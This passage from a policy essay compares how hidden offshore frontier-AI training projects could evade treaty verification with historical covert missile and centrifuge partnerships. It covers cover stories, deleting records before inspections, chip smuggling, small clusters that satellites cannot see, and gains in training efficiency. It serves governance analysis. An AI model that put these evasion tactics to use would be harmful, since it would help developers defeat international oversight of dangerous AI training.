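| Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, Condor II | February 1984 | 1984 (under 1) | December 1987 (4) | April 1990 in Argentina (6), 1991 in Iraq (7) |
| Pakistan and North Korea, missiles | December 1993 | By late 1997 (4) | April 1998 (4) | No clear end; shipments continued in 1999 (at least 5) |
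| Pakistan and North Korea, centrifuges | 1997 | 1999–2000 (2–3) | October 2002 (5) | Reportedly August 2002 (5) |

Several of these dates are debatable. The 1975 agreement between Israel and South Africa covered military ties in general, and counting instead from the start of the missile work in the early 1980s would shorten each figure in that row by about six years. The intelligence dates are the earliest that published evidence supports, and the intelligence services may well have known sooner.

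For AI, the time between a program's discovery and its end matters more than the program's total length. American officials had a reliable report of the Israeli–South African missile work three years before it stopped. They suspected the centrifuge trade for two or three years, and several governments knew about Condor II for six. A large training run takes months, so if governments reacted to a forbidden run at the same speed, the developer would finish and copy the model long before they agreed on a response.

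The draft treaty has much shorter deadlines. A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself and, if the treaty's council ordered an inspection, 24 hours to open the site. The weapons record gives no reason to expect governments to keep to such deadlines when the accused is useful to them.

All five rows describe arrangements that somebody exposed, so they cannot show how often such arrangements succeed. Suppose half of all secret partnerships were exposed after ten years and the other half never were. The public record would then show an average of ten years before exposure and no undetected cases.

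The weapons cases give real grounds for this worry. The exchange of uranium for tritium became public because a go-between had stood trial for extortion. Without that trial, the first row of the table would probably be missing. Nobody has yet proved who, if anyone, caused the flash of September 1979.

Braun and Chyba wrote *Proliferation Rings* (2004) soon after Libya exposed A. Q. Khan's network. They distinguished three problems: countries that build up weapons capabilities while outwardly keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, technology that leaks from companies or state programmes, and developing countries that supply one another. They found the trade among these countries "far more extensive than previously recognized". Much of it had already been going on for years when Libya, one of the customers, confessed.

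The bias also affects which kinds of partnership get into the record. A missile launch, a seized ship or several hundred foreigners in a seaside town attract attention. A small exchange of materials or drawings usually does not, unless the people involved fall out. Renting computing power is more like these small exchanges, so the table probably makes offshore AI work look easier to discover than it is. The record is also biased in the other direction, because governments may have stopped some partnerships early and never told anyone. Knowing about those successes would not help anyone estimate how many partnerships remain hidden.

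### What a host country could still shield

Moving abroad would give an AI developer less legal protection than it gave the Condor II partners, whose suppliers' governments had no common rule against the project for its first three years. An AI treaty could from the start cover the sponsor, the host and the people working remotely, and the American rule of November 2026 already applies to data centres abroad through the chips they buy.

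Suppliers have this leverage only while the host country needs more chips. A country that already has a large stock loses nothing immediately if its suppliers cut it off. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of AI chips at only a few years, so the pressure would grow, but the country could complete many training runs in that time.

It also matters whether China joins, because it has its own emerging chip industry. Inspectors could follow its chips from the factory if it were a member, but if it stayed outside, it could supply other countries that had refused to sign. Braun and Chyba warned about this kind of trade. *Coping with the Nuclear Genie*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarised their warning that keeping technology safe in developed countries is no longer enough once other countries can supply one another.

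A developer working far from inspectors would be protected almost as well as the German pilots at Lipetsk were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) groups possible checks into six layers, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some relying on people. The checks include records that chips produce of their own work, taps on network cables, sensors that measure how much computing a site does, and repeating part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. Nearly all of these need a cooperative operator or access to the building. An unwilling host can refuse both, which leaves mainly the methods that rely on people.

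Checking chips remotely would solve much of this problem. But Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and they expect good mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. Tracking software would not be enough in the meantime, because owners could decline to install the update.

Inspectors could miss evidence even if they had access to the building. During the 24 hours before an inspection, officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles, so the operator could hardly remove thousands of chips. But staff could delete records and send the model abroad over the network. By contrast, South Africa's crew needed a whole night to clear the Kalahari test site, and they still had to bury equipment there.

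A cover story would be easier to maintain for frontier AI than in any of the weapons cases. Argentina claimed that its missile was a satellite launcher, but the size of the order showed that this was false. A data centre can serve ordinary customers with most of its chips and train a forbidden model with the rest, so its operator would not have to invent a purpose for it. The two uses look the same from outside the building, though inspectors inside can tell them apart to some extent, because training with the methods of 2025 required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did.

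Political protection by an ally is the shield the treaty would change least. The United States did not cut Israel's aid and tolerated Pakistan's centrifuges because it needed both countries. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, and both would have to agree to inspect a suspected site. Either could therefore protect a friendly host by refusing.

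Scher and colleagues partly provide for this. Each of the two powers would run its own verification effort, and a member with credible evidence could take protective action without waiting for the council, which would review the case afterwards. But instead of an inspection, which an ally can block, this action could be an attack on that ally's friend. Governments that avoided a quarrel over missile parts would probably hesitate even longer over such an attack.

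Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found important similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. In both fields, inspectors have to deal with governments as well as companies, protect secrets and account for goods that also have peaceful uses. But states gave AI security a fairly low priority and were less willing to accept burdensome verification, though Baker thought this might change as the dangers became more pressing. Attitudes could change more slowly in host countries, which would bear much of the inconvenience of inspections aimed at other countries' developers.

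### What could give an offshore project away

The best source of evidence is the chip trade. Consen could buy missile technology from dozens of firms in several countries, but AI developers have few chip suppliers to choose from. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that the chips need. These companies' sales records would let investigators trace most chips at least to the first buyer.

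Tracing often stops at that point. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips to China by late 2025. Even 100,000 is more than enough to train a frontier model.

Customs officers have fewer chances to help enforce a limit on frontier AI than they had with missiles. In the Helmy case they could seize a box at an airfield, and Condor II needed such deliveries year after year. A data centre needs one large delivery of chips, after which data and finished models can travel by cable or on ordinary-looking hard drives.

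Insiders exposed some of the best-kept secrets in the weapons cases, including Junkers' factory in Moscow and Israel's reactor at Dimona. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification for every cluster size they consider, and their draft would give informants and their families asylum. A frontier AI project also involves a fair number of potential informants. DeepSeek listed 199 contributors to its V3 model, and OpenAI listed 470 for GPT-5.

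But nearly all of these people could stay in the sponsor's country and never see the data centre. The host's technicians would know that a customer was using many chips but not necessarily what for. The people who understood the project would therefore be under the sponsor's control, and few locals would see them, whereas locals inevitably saw the several hundred Israelis at Overberg.

Journalists have been the main source of information on Chinese training abroad so far. They found Alibaba in Johor and INF Tech in Jakarta while such contracts were mostly legal, and INF Tech was willing to comment. If the contracts were illegal, companies would have much more reason to hide them. The press would still find some, but its recent success is weak evidence of how many it would find.

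Satellites are very good at finding large data centres but poor at finding small ones. The table below uses Scher and colleagues' training times for the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and their ratings of how useful satellite and aerial pictures are for international verification. The times assume that chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their theoretical speed, and those for 10<sup>26</sup> operations are a hundred times as long. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

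| H100s or equivalent | Power for the chips | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Satellite and aerial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1 day | 4 months | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | 3 years | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | 32 years | No use |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 200 years | No use |

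A cluster that could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a few months is large enough to see from above and needs a strong electricity connection. Scher and colleagues propose inspecting any site with unusually high electricity consumption, including aluminium smelters, which could be used to hide chips. Centrifuge plants have no such signature, and North Korea built one at Yongbyon unnoticed.

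A 10<sup>24</sup> run is much easier to hide. A cluster of 1,000 chips could finish one in less than two weeks, using about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes.

Seeing a data centre also reveals less than seeing a missile launch. A launch from Overberg was itself evidence of missile development, whereas photographs of a data centre in Johor prove only that it has chips, which nobody disputes. To find out what the chips were doing, investigators would need records, access or an informant.

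Exposure might also come too late to help. Argentina's missile engines were physical objects, so the United States could insist that Argentina destroy them, even if it took three years. A finished model is a file, and once the developer has copied it, closing the data centre prevents the next model but does not remove the existing one. Similarly, Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models whose parameters are already public and limit only further training, because they see no feasible way to prevent that use. Pakistan's centrifuge samples caused the same problem on a smaller scale, but North Korea still needed years and thousands of machines to make use of them.

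### What a small cluster can do as training becomes more efficient

All these checks become harder if a developer needs fewer chips. A cluster of about 760 H100s, the threshold in the American rule, performs about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> useful operations a year if it trains with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. It would take ten and a half years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it looks harmless.

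But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests of AI models on a single scale and used it to estimate that the number of operations needed falls about sixfold a year. This is higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. Scher and colleagues used an older figure of threefold.

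To match today's 10<sup>26</sup> run within one year, the small cluster needs methods about 10.5 times as efficient as today's. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the wait for those methods is about 16 months (6<sup>*t*</sup> = 10.5 gives *t* = 1.3 years). The developer could then train for a year and have the model 28 months from now. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the wait would be about 26 months and the total a little over three years.

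Even without any progress, the same cluster could break Scher and colleagues' 10<sup>24</sup> cap in less than six weeks. The American threshold restricts Chinese companies' access to large clusters and was never meant to enforce such a cap. Scher and colleagues would leave only clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to complete a 10<sup>24</sup> run.

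The example is probably too favourable to the developer, because it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments before the final run and assumes that a small cluster benefits fully from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, the same technique makes a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. A 760-chip cluster's run would be near the upper end of that range, so the smaller benefit might delay the developer by months but would be unlikely to stop it.

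Where the improvements would come from matters more. If a treaty limited training but allowed research, and developers kept publishing their methods, an offshore project could use the improvements without doing the research. If the treaty also stopped research, the project would have to make its own discoveries.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into more efficient training, although they dislike the idea, because otherwise the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink every year. If training efficiency tripled annually, their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two within two years. If it rose sixfold annually, the limit would have to fall below half a chip in the same period, and governments would be trying to monitor ordinary computers. But a research ban would be hard to enforce in host countries because, as Scher and colleagues recognise, a few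 researchers with modest hardware are much easier to hide than a data centre.

Recent figures from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggest that the problem is closer than many had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of these advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. The 760-chip cluster could reach 10<sup>25</sup> in about a year, and 10,000 H100s could reach it in a month.

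The disclosure immediately started an argument about treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. backslashN singled out Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their new training methods. Publishing these methods is safe only if governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

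Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more computation. Nesov guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, had needed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that newer methods might reduce this by a factor of three. If so, matching it would still take 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a cluster that satellites can see. These numbers are speculative. Monitoring large clusters still works if the dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models, but not if they appear in models that a few hundred chips can train.

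Kaplan's article was about replacing or supplementing limits on computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, pretraining loss does not depend on the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

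A limit based on loss would also be harder to check abroad than one based on computing. Governments can roughly estimate how much computing a foreign data centre does from its chips and electricity use, but to learn a model's loss they would need the developer's own figures or permission to test the model. A developer that had gone abroad to avoid the limit would have little reason to provide either.
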